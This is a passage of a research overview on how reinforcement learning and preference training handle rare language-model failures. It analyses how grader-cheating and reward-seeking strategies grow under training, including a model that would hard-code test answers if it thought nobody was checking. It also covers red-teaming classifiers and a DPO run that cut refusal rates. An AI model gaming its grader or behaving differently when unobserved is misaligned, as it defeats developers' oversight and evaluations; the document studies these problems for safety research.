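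Reflection's main numerical test used a companion equation for the reward, in which reward rises at a rate of κη times its standard deviation within a group. The company fitted κη on one run and predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the score the model could reach by keeping the best of several attempts. This is good evidence that a single constant carries over from one run to another.

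There is less evidence for the behaviour equation itself. With the same constant and measurements from before RL, it predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection's examples are unnecessary markdown formatting and heavily templated answers. Reflection measured π and g from a few dozen groups of responses, which is plenty for a formatting habit, but a sample that size would almost certainly contain no case of a one-in-a-million failure. Applying the equation to catastrophic acts means extrapolating it by several orders of magnitude, to a very different kind of behaviour.

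### Each tenfold reduction takes longer

Reflection doesn't work out what its equation implies for very rare behaviours. What follows extends the equation to them, and the company didn't test the result.

When π is small, 1 − π is close to one and L is close to log π. If g is fixed and negative, the equation becomes

dπ/dt ≈ −2κη|g|π², which is the same as d(1/π)/dt ≈ 2κη|g|

The average number of samples per failure, 1/π, rises by the same amount with every batch. Going from 100 samples per failure to 1,000 is an increase of 900, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 is an increase of 9,000, so each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many batches as the one before.

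However, g may not stay fixed. If the behaviour is the only thing that makes rewards differ within a group, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the behaviour becomes rare. A failure's reward is then more standard deviations below the rest, and g is −1/√(π(1 − π)). With this g in the equation, 1/√π grows linearly instead of 1/π, and each tenfold reduction in π takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the last.

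If the first reduction takes a day (an invented figure), the rest take this long:

| Fall in the failure rate | With g fixed | If the failure is the only source of reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 days | 3.2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 1,000 days | 32 days |

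The right-hand column is too optimistic for groups of ordinary size. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that the only correct response in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct response when half the group is correct. By the same calculation, a lone bad response has an advantage of −3.87, and no advantage in a group of 16 can be larger in size. Once the behaviour is much rarer than one in 16, g stops growing in size and the tenfold rule applies again. For the right-hand column to hold down to one in a million, a developer would need groups of roughly a million responses.

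The same limit means that a harsher penalty may not help. If 15 of 16 responses receive the same reward and the other is penalised, its advantage is −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. If a developer skips the division by the standard deviation, a bigger penalty does produce a bigger update, but training would then depend on occasional, very large updates, each caused by a single response.

Most groups never contain a rare behaviour. At a rate of one in 10,000, a group of 16 responses has a 1 − 0.9999^16 chance of containing it at least once, which is about 0.16%, or one group in 625. If all responses without the behaviour earn the same reward, the other 624 groups produce no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) includes a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight. The share of groups with identical rewards closely matched p^G + (1 − p)^G,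 where p is the success rate and G is the group size. That share rose towards one during training because the simulated model answered more and more prompts correctly every time.

A trainer can discard such groups and draw new ones. In the simulation, this gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, it would take about 10,000 responses to get one useful group.

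This changes the earlier comparison between the common fault A (one in 1,000) and the rare fault B (one in 100 million), which assumed that training could cut B by a tenth for the effort of halving A. Ordinary RL would cut B by far less than that. For the same g, the fall in the failure rate per batch is proportional to π². If a B failure is a million times as harmful as an A failure, each batch would therefore remove about 10,000 times as much expected harm from A as from B. For the two reductions to be equal, a B failure would have to be ten billion times as harmful.

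This argument applies only to failures that are rare because the prompts that trigger them are rarely sampled. A developer who knows that the model gets doses in grains wrong can add such prompts to the training set. The failure rate π within those groups is close to one, and RL can work quickly once a few correct answers appear. The harder task for the developer is discovering that the model has a problem with grains.

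### How the slowdown could be weaker

The slowdown comes from the factor π in the update, which some versions of RL remove. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the model's output probabilities. In that analysis, a behaviour's score changes in proportion to its advantage alone. Its log-odds therefore fall at a steady rate, so each tenfold reduction in its odds takes the same time.

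But this result uses the exact expected advantage of every behaviour, including those the model hasn't sampled. Someone training from samples doesn't know how badly an unseen response would score. To get the same effect on average, they would have to multiply the update by 1/π whenever the behaviour appears, so a one-in-a-million response would move the weights a million times as far as usual. Natural policy gradient therefore removes the slowdown in theory, but in practice the failure still has to be found before training can correct it.

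A better reason to doubt the estimate is that behaviours in a real network share weights, so an update to one changes others. The equation treats them as separate units that compete for probability. Reflection saw this effect when it trained Beam's alignment model on tasks that required it to ask users follow-up questions. The model began asking unnecessary questions in other kinds of conversation, and the company had to add graders that penalized them. Such spillover could make a rare failure more common, or it could reduce the failure much faster than the equation predicts if the failure resembles something common that training already punishes.

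The other way to avoid the slowdown is to make the behaviour more common during training. Reflection planned to reward Beam for declining to answer factual questions when it didn't know the answer, but the starting model rarely declined, so RL had little to reinforce. The company first fine-tuned the model on examples of which about two thirds were abstentions, then chose RL questions on which the model's responses earned different rewards. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour can also sample it deliberately. RePULSe, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does this with a second model trained to find bad responses.

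### When later training rewards a rare behaviour

If later training rewards the behaviour, g becomes positive instead of negative, and the same equation describes growth, which is slow while the behaviour is rare and then speeds up. A developer who sees a harmful strategy once in 10,000 responses would therefore need to know whether later training will reward it.

Geodesic explores this in a toy model with three possible actions. In the simplest version, two actions earn the same high reward and the third earns less. Whichever of the two starts out more common is reinforced more strongly, so it becomes even more common and eventually dominates. Geodesic proves that the ratio of the more common action to the less common one always increases when training follows the exact gradient. When updates come from small samples and the two start out equal, chance in the first few batches can decide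 which one dominates.

Suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat the grader, which always works. If both strategies are equally common at the start, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest strategy first, and an evaluation at that point would look good. But cheating still earns more reward, so it keeps becoming more common and takes over with enough further training. When training follows the exact gradient, the action with the highest reward always wins eventually, and a low starting probability only delays it.

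A more rewarding strategy can also fall further behind a more common one at first. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a numerical example under GRPO. In it, 80% of responses take an action that never earns the higher reward, 19% take one that earns it 90% of the time, and 1% take one that always earns it. The second and third actions both become more common at the expense of the first, but the third initially grows by a smaller percentage than the second.

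When two actions earn equal rewards, the same analysis predicts that the gap between them stops widening once the unrewarded action has disappeared. The less common action then stays at whatever share it has reached, and a later stage of training with a different reward could make it more common again.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Some rare strategies may be useful on many tasks. Apollo Research's Alex Meinke distinguishes *reward hacking*, in which a model takes unintended actions that earn high reward, from *reward-seeking*, in which it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking. A model considers hard-coding the answers to a set of software tests, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. This behaviour is fine,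 but it might change if the model thought nobody was checking.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how reasoning about reward could spread. In each training environment, the simulated model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on local skills, meaning habits that work in that environment. It earns an average reward of s from the first approach and l from the second, so its expected reward is ps + (1 − p)l. Training changes p, s and l together, and the more often the model uses an approach, the faster that approach's average reward rises.

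In a single environment, a rare habit of reward-seeking often loses to skills specific to that environment, which get nearly all the practice and catch up before reward-seeking has spread. Adding environments changes this if reward-seeking transfers between them and the local skills don't. For example, knowing how one set of software tests works helps little with a different kind of task, but asking what a grader would like applies to both. Training in each environment then strengthens the same reward-seeking habit, while the local skills have to develop separately.

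In the simulations, a rarer starting habit needed more varied training before it could take over, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. So no particular starting rate is safe in general, because a rate that is harmless in a narrow training run could be high enough for reward-seeking to take over in a broad one.

The model assumes that every response either is or isn't reward-seeking, that transfer between environments adds up, and that practising local skills doesn't improve reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* calls these assumptions strong and unrealistic. A commenter on the post also objects that the model ignores the extra effort reward-seeking takes. If the AI being trained needs the local skill in every environment anyway, thinking about the grader as well may not be worth that effort.

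In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on real RL runs, which gives it firmer support than the toy models have. It is meant to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address them directly.

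Direct evidence that RL increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of an RL run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that RL doesn't always have this effect. Either outcome is possible in the toy models, depending on how common the habit was at the start and how varied the training was.

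### When to suppress a small seed early

A rough calculation with Reflection's equation shows why a behaviour's small starting share (its *seed*) can matter more than its present rate suggests, though this again goes well beyond anything the company tested. If g is fixed and positive, 1/π falls by a constant amount per batch, so the time a behaviour needs to become common is roughly proportional to 1/π at the start. A behaviour with a seed one-tenth the size would take about ten times as long to become common.

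Suppose a model starts out using a cheating strategy one time in 1,000, and the strategy would take over after about a week of RL. If the run lasts four weeks, the developer ends up with a useless model that nearly always cheats. If the starting rate had been one in 10,000, the same run would have raised it only to about one in 6,000, and the model would look fine. Most evaluations would miss the initial difference between the two models, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering the starting rate further, to one in 100,000, would have gained very little, because at one in 10,000 the run was already too short for cheating to take over.

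Early suppression therefore helps most when a behaviour's initial rate is near the level at which the planned training would make it common. It helps less if the developer keeps extending the run, because the extra training gives the behaviour more time to become common. It also helps less if the optimizer behaves like natural policy gradient, because cutting the initial rate tenfold would then delay the behaviour by only a fixed amount of time.

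Random sampling makes the threshold less sharp. Reflection's post-training campaign for Beam generated more than 100 million responses. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt would have appeared about 100 times, and GRPO would have strongly reinforced each appearance that beat the rest of its group. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that were safe under the exact gradient still led to cheating when the model happened to sample cheating early.

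Fixing the reward is an alternative that takes less work than suppression. If a grader can recognise the cheating and score it below honest work, g becomes negative and the seed shrinks by itself. Reflection used its forecasts this way, adding filters and changing rewards to reduce unwanted formatting habits. Fixing the reward is usually the better choice when the fault is visible in the response, because it works for seeds of any size and keeps working if training runs longer than planned.

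Adjusting RL based on a model's outputs doesn't help when the grader can't distinguish good motives from bad ones. Geodesic's last toy model includes two motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Both earn equal rewards, so the motive that starts out more common ends up dominant, even if it is the worse one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that a reward function evaluates only the behaviours and motives that the model happens to explore. Training before RL can help most when the grader can't distinguish the motives, because it can change their starting proportions. But in those cases developers will also find it hardest to measure how common the worse motive is before RL, or to check that the earlier training made it less common.

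## What happens when a model is trained against outputs it would hardly ever write

Reinforcement learning is slow to suppress a rare response because the model must produce the response before training can penalise it. A developer who knows what the bad response looks like can instead write it out and train the model to make it less likely. This lowers a probability that was already almost zero, but the same update can shift far more probability between responses that the developer didn't want to change.

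### Unlikelihood training

An early version of this idea, *unlikelihood training*, was designed to reduce repetition. Language models of the time often repeated a word or phrase over and over when they always picked the most likely next token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 44% of the four-word sequences in their model's text were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human writing.

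The method lists tokens that the model shouldn't write next and adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each, where p is the token's probability. The loss is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches one. At first the researchers listed every earlier word in the passage except the correct next word. In a second stage of only 1,500 updates, they also let the model write its own continuations and penalised the words in repeated phrases. Duplicates fell to 5.8%, and crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons. The model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7.

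Welleck and colleagues mention a related method, negative training, which He and Glass used to stop dialogue models from giving malicious replies. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the unlikelihood loss with reinforcement learning, again to reduce repetition.

Repetition suited the method because the model gave repeated words a high probability. The loss was therefore large, and training had plenty of probability to remove. For a one-in-a-million failure, the loss is small because the model already gives that output very little probability.

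### How hard each loss pushes on a rare token

A token's *logit* is the score that softmax turns into its probability, p. Suppose a developer takes one training step of size 1 directly on the logits to make an unwanted token less likely. Unlikelihood training lowers the token's logit by p, while minimising log p lowers it by 1 − p. The two reductions are equal when p is one half. When p is 0.0001, unlikelihood training lowers the logit by 0.0001, while minimising log p lowers it by 0.9999, close to the maximum of 1.

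Both methods also raise the logits of all other tokens. Lowering log p raises each logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the tokens that were already likely gain the most.

For example, suppose a model is asked how long cooked chicken keeps and can give only three answers, each treated as one token. The developer wants to get rid of the answer "three weeks".

| | "Three days" | "Four days" | "Three weeks" |
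|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 |
| After one unlikelihood step | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 |
| After one step that lowers log p | 0.777 | 0.223 | 0.00002 |

The unlikelihood step changes almost nothing. The other step cuts the probability of the bad answer, "three weeks", to a fifth of what it was. It also raises the probability of "three days" by about 0.077. Nearly all of that comes from "four days", a good answer, which loses over 900 times as much probability as "three weeks" does.

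Unlikelihood training is safer here only because it changes the model so little. Its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of log p and is p/(1 − p) times as large. With about 25,000 unlikelihood steps, the developer could reduce the probability of "three weeks" to 0.00002, but "four days" would then lose slightly more probability than it did in the single large step. Welleck and colleagues trained on ordinary text at the same time, which would raise the probability of a good answer again if the text contained it.

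The side effects are much smaller when the unwanted answer is common. If "four days" were the wrong answer, one step that lowered its log p would cut its probability from 30% to about 10%, and almost all the probability that moved would come from that answer. Other outputs would still become more likely, and *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the token-level form of unlikelihood training for making irrelevant words more likely.

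### DPO keeps pushing

Direct preference optimization lets a developer supply the bad response by hand, so it is an obvious choice for training against rare failures. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give its gradient, which amounts to the following update:

change in weights ∝ c × [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)], with c = β × σ(−βΔ)

Here β is a setting the developer chooses, and Δ measures how much further apart the two log-probabilities are than in the frozen starting model. The rejected term lowers log π directly, so it behaves like the last row of the table.

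The factor c is supposed to weaken the push once the model separates the two responses well. But c depends on how much the model has changed since training began, not on how rare the rejected response was initially. At the first step Δ is zero, so c is β/2 whether the rejected response had a probability of one in ten or one in a billion.

The push also weakens slowly. With β at 0.1, a common setting, c halves only when Δ reaches about 11. By then, the rejected response has become about 59,000 times less likely relative to the preferred one. If the preferred response's probability stayed the same, a rejected response that began at one in 10,000 would fall to about one in 600 million before the push halved. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, similarly finds that DPO's weighting often fails to damp the push enough on "easy negatives",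 rejected responses that the model already separates well from preferred ones.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss can approach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability, π, to zero, whatever happens to the preferred response. It also shows that the gradient with respect to π contains a factor of 1/π, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. The softmax multiplies that factor by π(1 − π), so the size of the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds c, but it also doesn't shrink as the response gets rarer.

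The preferred response in each pair gives some protection. At the first token where the two responses differ, both terms of the loss act on the same set of probabilities, so their effects cancel on every logit except those of the two differing tokens. After that, the model is predicting from different preceding text in each response, so the effects no longer cancel. In a long response, most tokens come after this first difference.

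### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the pattern in the chicken example the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that training against one output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining output. Other outputs usually gain probability if they were already likely and lose it if they were unlikely. This tendency is stronger when the model is very confident or when the penalised output was rare.

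They demonstrated it on a toy classifier with 50 possible outputs, a few of them likely. When they trained it against the most likely output, that output's probability went to the other likely ones and the rest hardly changed. When they instead trained it against an output with a probability of about one in 100,000, the top output's probability rose sharply and every other output's fell, including those that had been fairly likely.

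The same thing happened in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs of responses from existing datasets, which are off-policy for the models they trained. They tracked preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, unrelated answers and random strings of words, and all of them became less likely over training. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position. That total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of its own training examples.

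Whether squeezing does harm depends on the model's most likely response. If the model would most likely refuse to help a burglar, squeezing makes the refusal even more likely and may suppress other rare failures on the same prompt. But the most likely tokens don't always add up to a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing helps explain why models repeat phrases after long DPO training. Training hard against rare outputs may therefore bring back the repetition that unlikelihood training was meant to cure. Performance also seems to suffer on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

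The experiments also give some support for training on rare failures. Paraphrases of the rejected responses fell in probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred ones, although neither appeared in training. Making one wording of a bad answer less likely therefore carries over to other wordings, though this effect is hard to separate from the general decline.

### When the preferred response loses probability

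In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where DPO makes even the preferred response less likely. This is harmless if the probability shifts to responses that are just as good, but they found cases where it shifted to responses with the opposite meaning.

In their simplest experiment, each run trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The answers were one token long, and the training taught the model to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

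The explanation is that training on this pair moves the model's internal state along the vector it stores for the token "No" minus the vector it stores for "Never". Both words express disagreement, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and what remains can point towards "Yes". This effect depends on the two responses being similar, so it can occur even when the rejected one isn't rare.

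For longer responses, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score, CHES, that predicts which pairs will cause displacement:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. Researchers split a dataset by a score based on these two sums and trained on each part separately. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits separating the two responses did not usefully predict this loss.

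The most worrying result in "Unintentional Unalignment" is that training meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. The researchers took two models that had already had some safety training, sampled two responses to each unsafe request, and used DPO to favour refusals over compliance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests not used in training.

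For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled responses were refusals, and a reward model had picked one as the winner. Each of these pairs therefore trained the model against the other refusal. Such pairs become more common as the failure gets rarer. If a model refuses 99.99% of the time, about 99.98% of its pairs will consist of two refusals, and training on them does nothing to reduce compliance directly and may increase it.

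Developers who know about this fault can avoid it fairly easily. Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in two ways: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and adding a supervised loss on the preferred response. Filtering raised refusals more. DPO on human-labelled pairs from a range of other models didn't cause the drop either, which suggests that off-policy pairs are not always harmful. A clear contrast between the two responses can matter more than their source. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the usual recipe for safety training as pairing a harmful response with an appropriate refusal, which provides such a contrast.

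### Ways to limit the damage

The most natural remedy for squeezing is to use bad responses that the model has just produced, because these usually have a reasonable probability that training can reduce. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) support this with theory and experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, and recommend generating new pairs from the current model in each round of training. But if a failure rarely appears in samples, developers again have to wait for the model to produce it.

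Ren and Sutherland propose making the rejected response more likely before running DPO as usual. They do this by fine-tuning the model to imitate both responses in each pair. They tested this on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Before DPO, the model with the extra training was slightly worse than one without it. After four passes of DPO it was better, winning 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

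Teaching a model to give the rejected responses before applying DPO is reasonable for ordinary preference data, where the rejected response is often decent but worse than the preferred one. It is much stranger when the rejected response is a set of instructions for making a pathogen. The developer would have to teach the model to give those instructions and then rely on DPO to stop it, and the model might retain anything new it had learned from the examples even after it stopped giving them.

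*Gating* takes the opposite approach and weakens the push when the rejected response is already unlikely. In the main version of Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi compute s, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response, and multiply the rejected term by

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

When s is 0.2, the push has over 99% of its normal strength. At 0.1 it has half, and as s approaches zero it falls to about 0.7%. The gate also makes the model look less successful at separating the pair than it is, so c stays higher and the preferred response keeps getting a strong upward push.

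They compared this with other methods on Pythia-410M, a small open model. The table gives the average change in log-probability for each kind of response.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probabilities of unrelated responses by more than those of the rejected responses it targeted. The gate prevented most of this while still making the rejected responses about 1,500 times less likely. Fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses first helped only a little, which is hard to reconcile with the win rates that Ren and Sutherland report. But the two teams used different models, and win rates and log-probabilities measure different things, so both results may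 be right. Cal-DPO, an older variant that pulls the model's implied rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well as the gate.

Other variants work similarly. Cho and colleagues mix the trained model's probability for the rejected response with the frozen model's, so that driving the former to zero lowers the loss only slightly. *SLIME* (2026) adds a penalty when tokens in the rejected response become extremely unlikely. These repairs may help less in practice than in theory. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for the number of tests.

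These methods protect the model by training less against responses that are already unlikely, which also makes them less useful for eliminating rare failures. If a developer wants to reduce a response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, a gate that works as intended will mostly stop the training from doing so.

### Rare wording and rare behaviour

The gate may not work as intended, though, because it measures how unlikely the wording is, and a behaviour can be rare even when most of its wording is predictable. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" one time in a million, then writes out the instructions with a probability of 0.9 for each of the next 199 tokens. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 0.84, so the gate stays fully open. Conversely, a bad answer that a person has written in an unusual style could close the gate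 even if the model often gave the same bad advice in its own words.

Squeezing may do little harm in the "Sure" case. Only the first token is very unlikely, and the probability it loses goes mainly to the model's most likely opening, which is probably the start of a refusal. The tokens after it are likely, so training against them has more probability to remove. A failure spread over many unlikely words would produce more squeezing. A developer can't tell from the failure rate alone which kind of failure they have.

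The experiments are hard to apply to grave harms. Most of them track the log-probability of particular texts from general preference datasets, where the rejected answer is often only less helpful. They don't measure the elicitation probability of a dangerous behaviour before and after training. The refusal experiment comes closest, but its models failed to refuse about a fifth to a quarter of the time at the start, which is far from rare. The models also have at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model might better separate a harmful answer from similar harmless ones, or it might put so much probability on its top answer that squeezing gets worse.

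Preventing a sufficiently grave failure could justify the side effects. In the earlier example with a billion queries, cutting the rare fault B by a tenth avoided a million units of harm. Side effects would cancel that benefit if they caused an average of one thousandth of a unit of harm per query, as much as doubling the rate of the common fault A would. A slight loss of variety in answers about chicken probably does less harm than this, while a fall in refusals like Llama's could easily do more. The preference experiments show that side effects occur but don't measure their harm in the same units as a catastrophe's.

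### Penalising mistakes that the model does make

This evidence doesn't show that developers should train only on good examples. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of penalising bad responses in GRPO, where the model itself writes those responses. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and measured how one update changed the probability of the right answers.

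On-policy sampling doesn't remove displacement entirely. On some questions, the right answers became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. When Deng and colleagues dropped the penalties for wrong answers and trained only on right ones, the gains on many of these questions were several times larger. The wrong answers responsible were often nearly correct, such as a sound solution with the final answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalised every token in them, including the good reasoning they shared with the right answers.

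Yet dropping the penalties altogether lowered the final model's average performance on mathematics tests by 1.3%. It worked better to keep the penalties but weaken them on tokens that resembled the right answers, which improved results for models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Penalties can also do longer-term harm. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing during GRPO concentrates probability on tokens that are already dominant, so the model tries fewer alternative solutions as training goes on.

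The case for negative examples is therefore strongest when the model makes the mistake often enough for the developer to sample it. This includes mistakes that are rare only because the situation is rare, such as wrong conversions of doses in grains, once the developer has prompts that trigger them.

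## Experiments that search for rare failures and train on them

Developers can look for rare failures in two ways. They can search for bad responses to a fixed prompt, which suits failures that occur in only a small fraction of the responses to that prompt. They can also search for prompts that make a bad response likely, which suits failures that occur mainly in unusual situations. Researchers have done much more work on finding prompts.

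### Searching for bad responses

In RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to find bad responses while RL improves the main model. The second model aims for a *target distribution*, which favours responses that earn low rewards but that the main model might still produce:

target share ∝ P(response) × exp(−β × reward)

Here P is the response's probability under the main model, and β sets how strongly the target favours low-reward responses. Suppose the main model, when asked how long chicken keeps, answers "three days" 99.99% of the time, for a reward of 5, and "three weeks" 0.01% of the time, for a reward of −5. With β at 1, a sampler that matched the target would answer "three weeks" about 69% of the time, instead of once in 10,000 attempts.

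Sampling from the target exactly isn't practical, so the second model learns to approximate it, and importance weights correct for some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues train it to cover as many kinds of bad response as possible, because a sampler that kept finding the same one would leave the others alone. The main model then gets this update:

change in weights ∝ (average of A × ∇ log P over its own responses) − α × (average of ∇ log P over the target)

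The average over the model's own responses is ordinary RL. The average over the target makes bad responses less likely, and α sets its weight. Because this second term lowers log P directly, it could also reduce the probability of good answers, as DPO can. The RL term gives some protection, because it penalises any poor answers that become common as a result.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a problem small enough that they could add up the probability of every bad completion. DistilGPT2, a very small model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion was bad if it contained anything from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary RL reduced the total probability quickly and then made little more progress, as expected from the RL update rule. RePULSe kept reducing it and finished much lower, with almost the same average reward.

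They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. The models generated up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively, and a response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a very low cut-off. For a fair comparison, every method got the same number of samples. RePULSe samples from two models, so it made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad responses, at least where bad responses were rarest. It also beat a version in which the main model had to find its own bad responses, so the second model seems to justify the extra sampling. An automated attack that adds optimised text to a prompt also succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, but this test used only ten prompts per model.

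Each evaluation drew 50,000 responses from the smaller model and 10,000 from the larger one, which is too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure. The same reward model supplied the training signal and classified responses as bad. If it missed some kind of bad response, RePULSe wouldn't train against that kind and the evaluation wouldn't count it.

Zhao and colleagues name further limits. They used a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, so RePULSe's training was nearly finished with half as many updates as ordinary methods had. With weaker penalties, it did much worse than those methods. They expect it would do better than them with enough computing power, but they haven't shown this. They also warn that a starting model that already behaves well may give the second model too little to learn from. This is the most worrying limit for rare failures, because developers would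 want to use the method on models that have already had safety training. A capable second model would also be good at producing harmful text, so the developer would have to protect it from theft.

RePULSe is related to an older kind of RL that maximises the average reward of the worst few per cent of outcomes, a quantity called *conditional value at risk*. The simplest version samples as usual and keeps only the outcomes below the cut-off, so training on the worst 1% discards 99 of every 100 samples. Zhao and colleagues say that this research has mostly dealt with small decision problems. Even the worst 1% is a very broad target for training against rare failures, because a one-in-a-million failure makes up only one in 10,000 of those outcomes and the rest are ordinary bad answers.

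### Paying people to find failures

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two projects from 2022 to illustrate the main ways to search for attack prompts. Ganguli and colleagues collected attacks from human red-teamers. This gives developers a fixed dataset to train on, but attackers can change their approach once the model has learned to deflect those attacks. Perez and colleagues used RL to train one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward.

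*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on attacks devised by people could almost eliminate one kind of failure. The system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not allowed to describe an injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected any that it scored as too likely to contain an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

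The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier would miss, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept the paraphrases that also got through, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. This gave 4,904 more.

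Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier, and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. But the training data had come from these same kinds of attack, so the result only covers new examples of familiar attacks.

The team also tested the classifiers on about 100,000 ordinary continuations, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two. The low miss rate seems to come mainly from a very strict cut-off, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Adversarial training made failures harder to find on purpose but didn't measurably reduce them in ordinary use. With so few failures, though, the test could easily have failed to detect a halving of the failure rate.

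Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, later added a note to its announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. The team had hoped for a classifier that never let an injury through. After publication, a team member used the tool to get a graphic death past the final classifier in about 40 minutes. The contractors had mostly found borderline injuries, so the training data contained few of the worst ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, which would make those attacks harder without making the classifier much safer elsewhere. They didn't rule out adversarial training, since a larger model and more frequent retraining might have done better.

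### Training against an automated attacker

People are slow and expensive attackers. At 13 minutes each, the 4,904 examples from the last round would have taken more than 1,000 hours. Recent experiments instead use a language model as the attacker and update it as the defending model improves.

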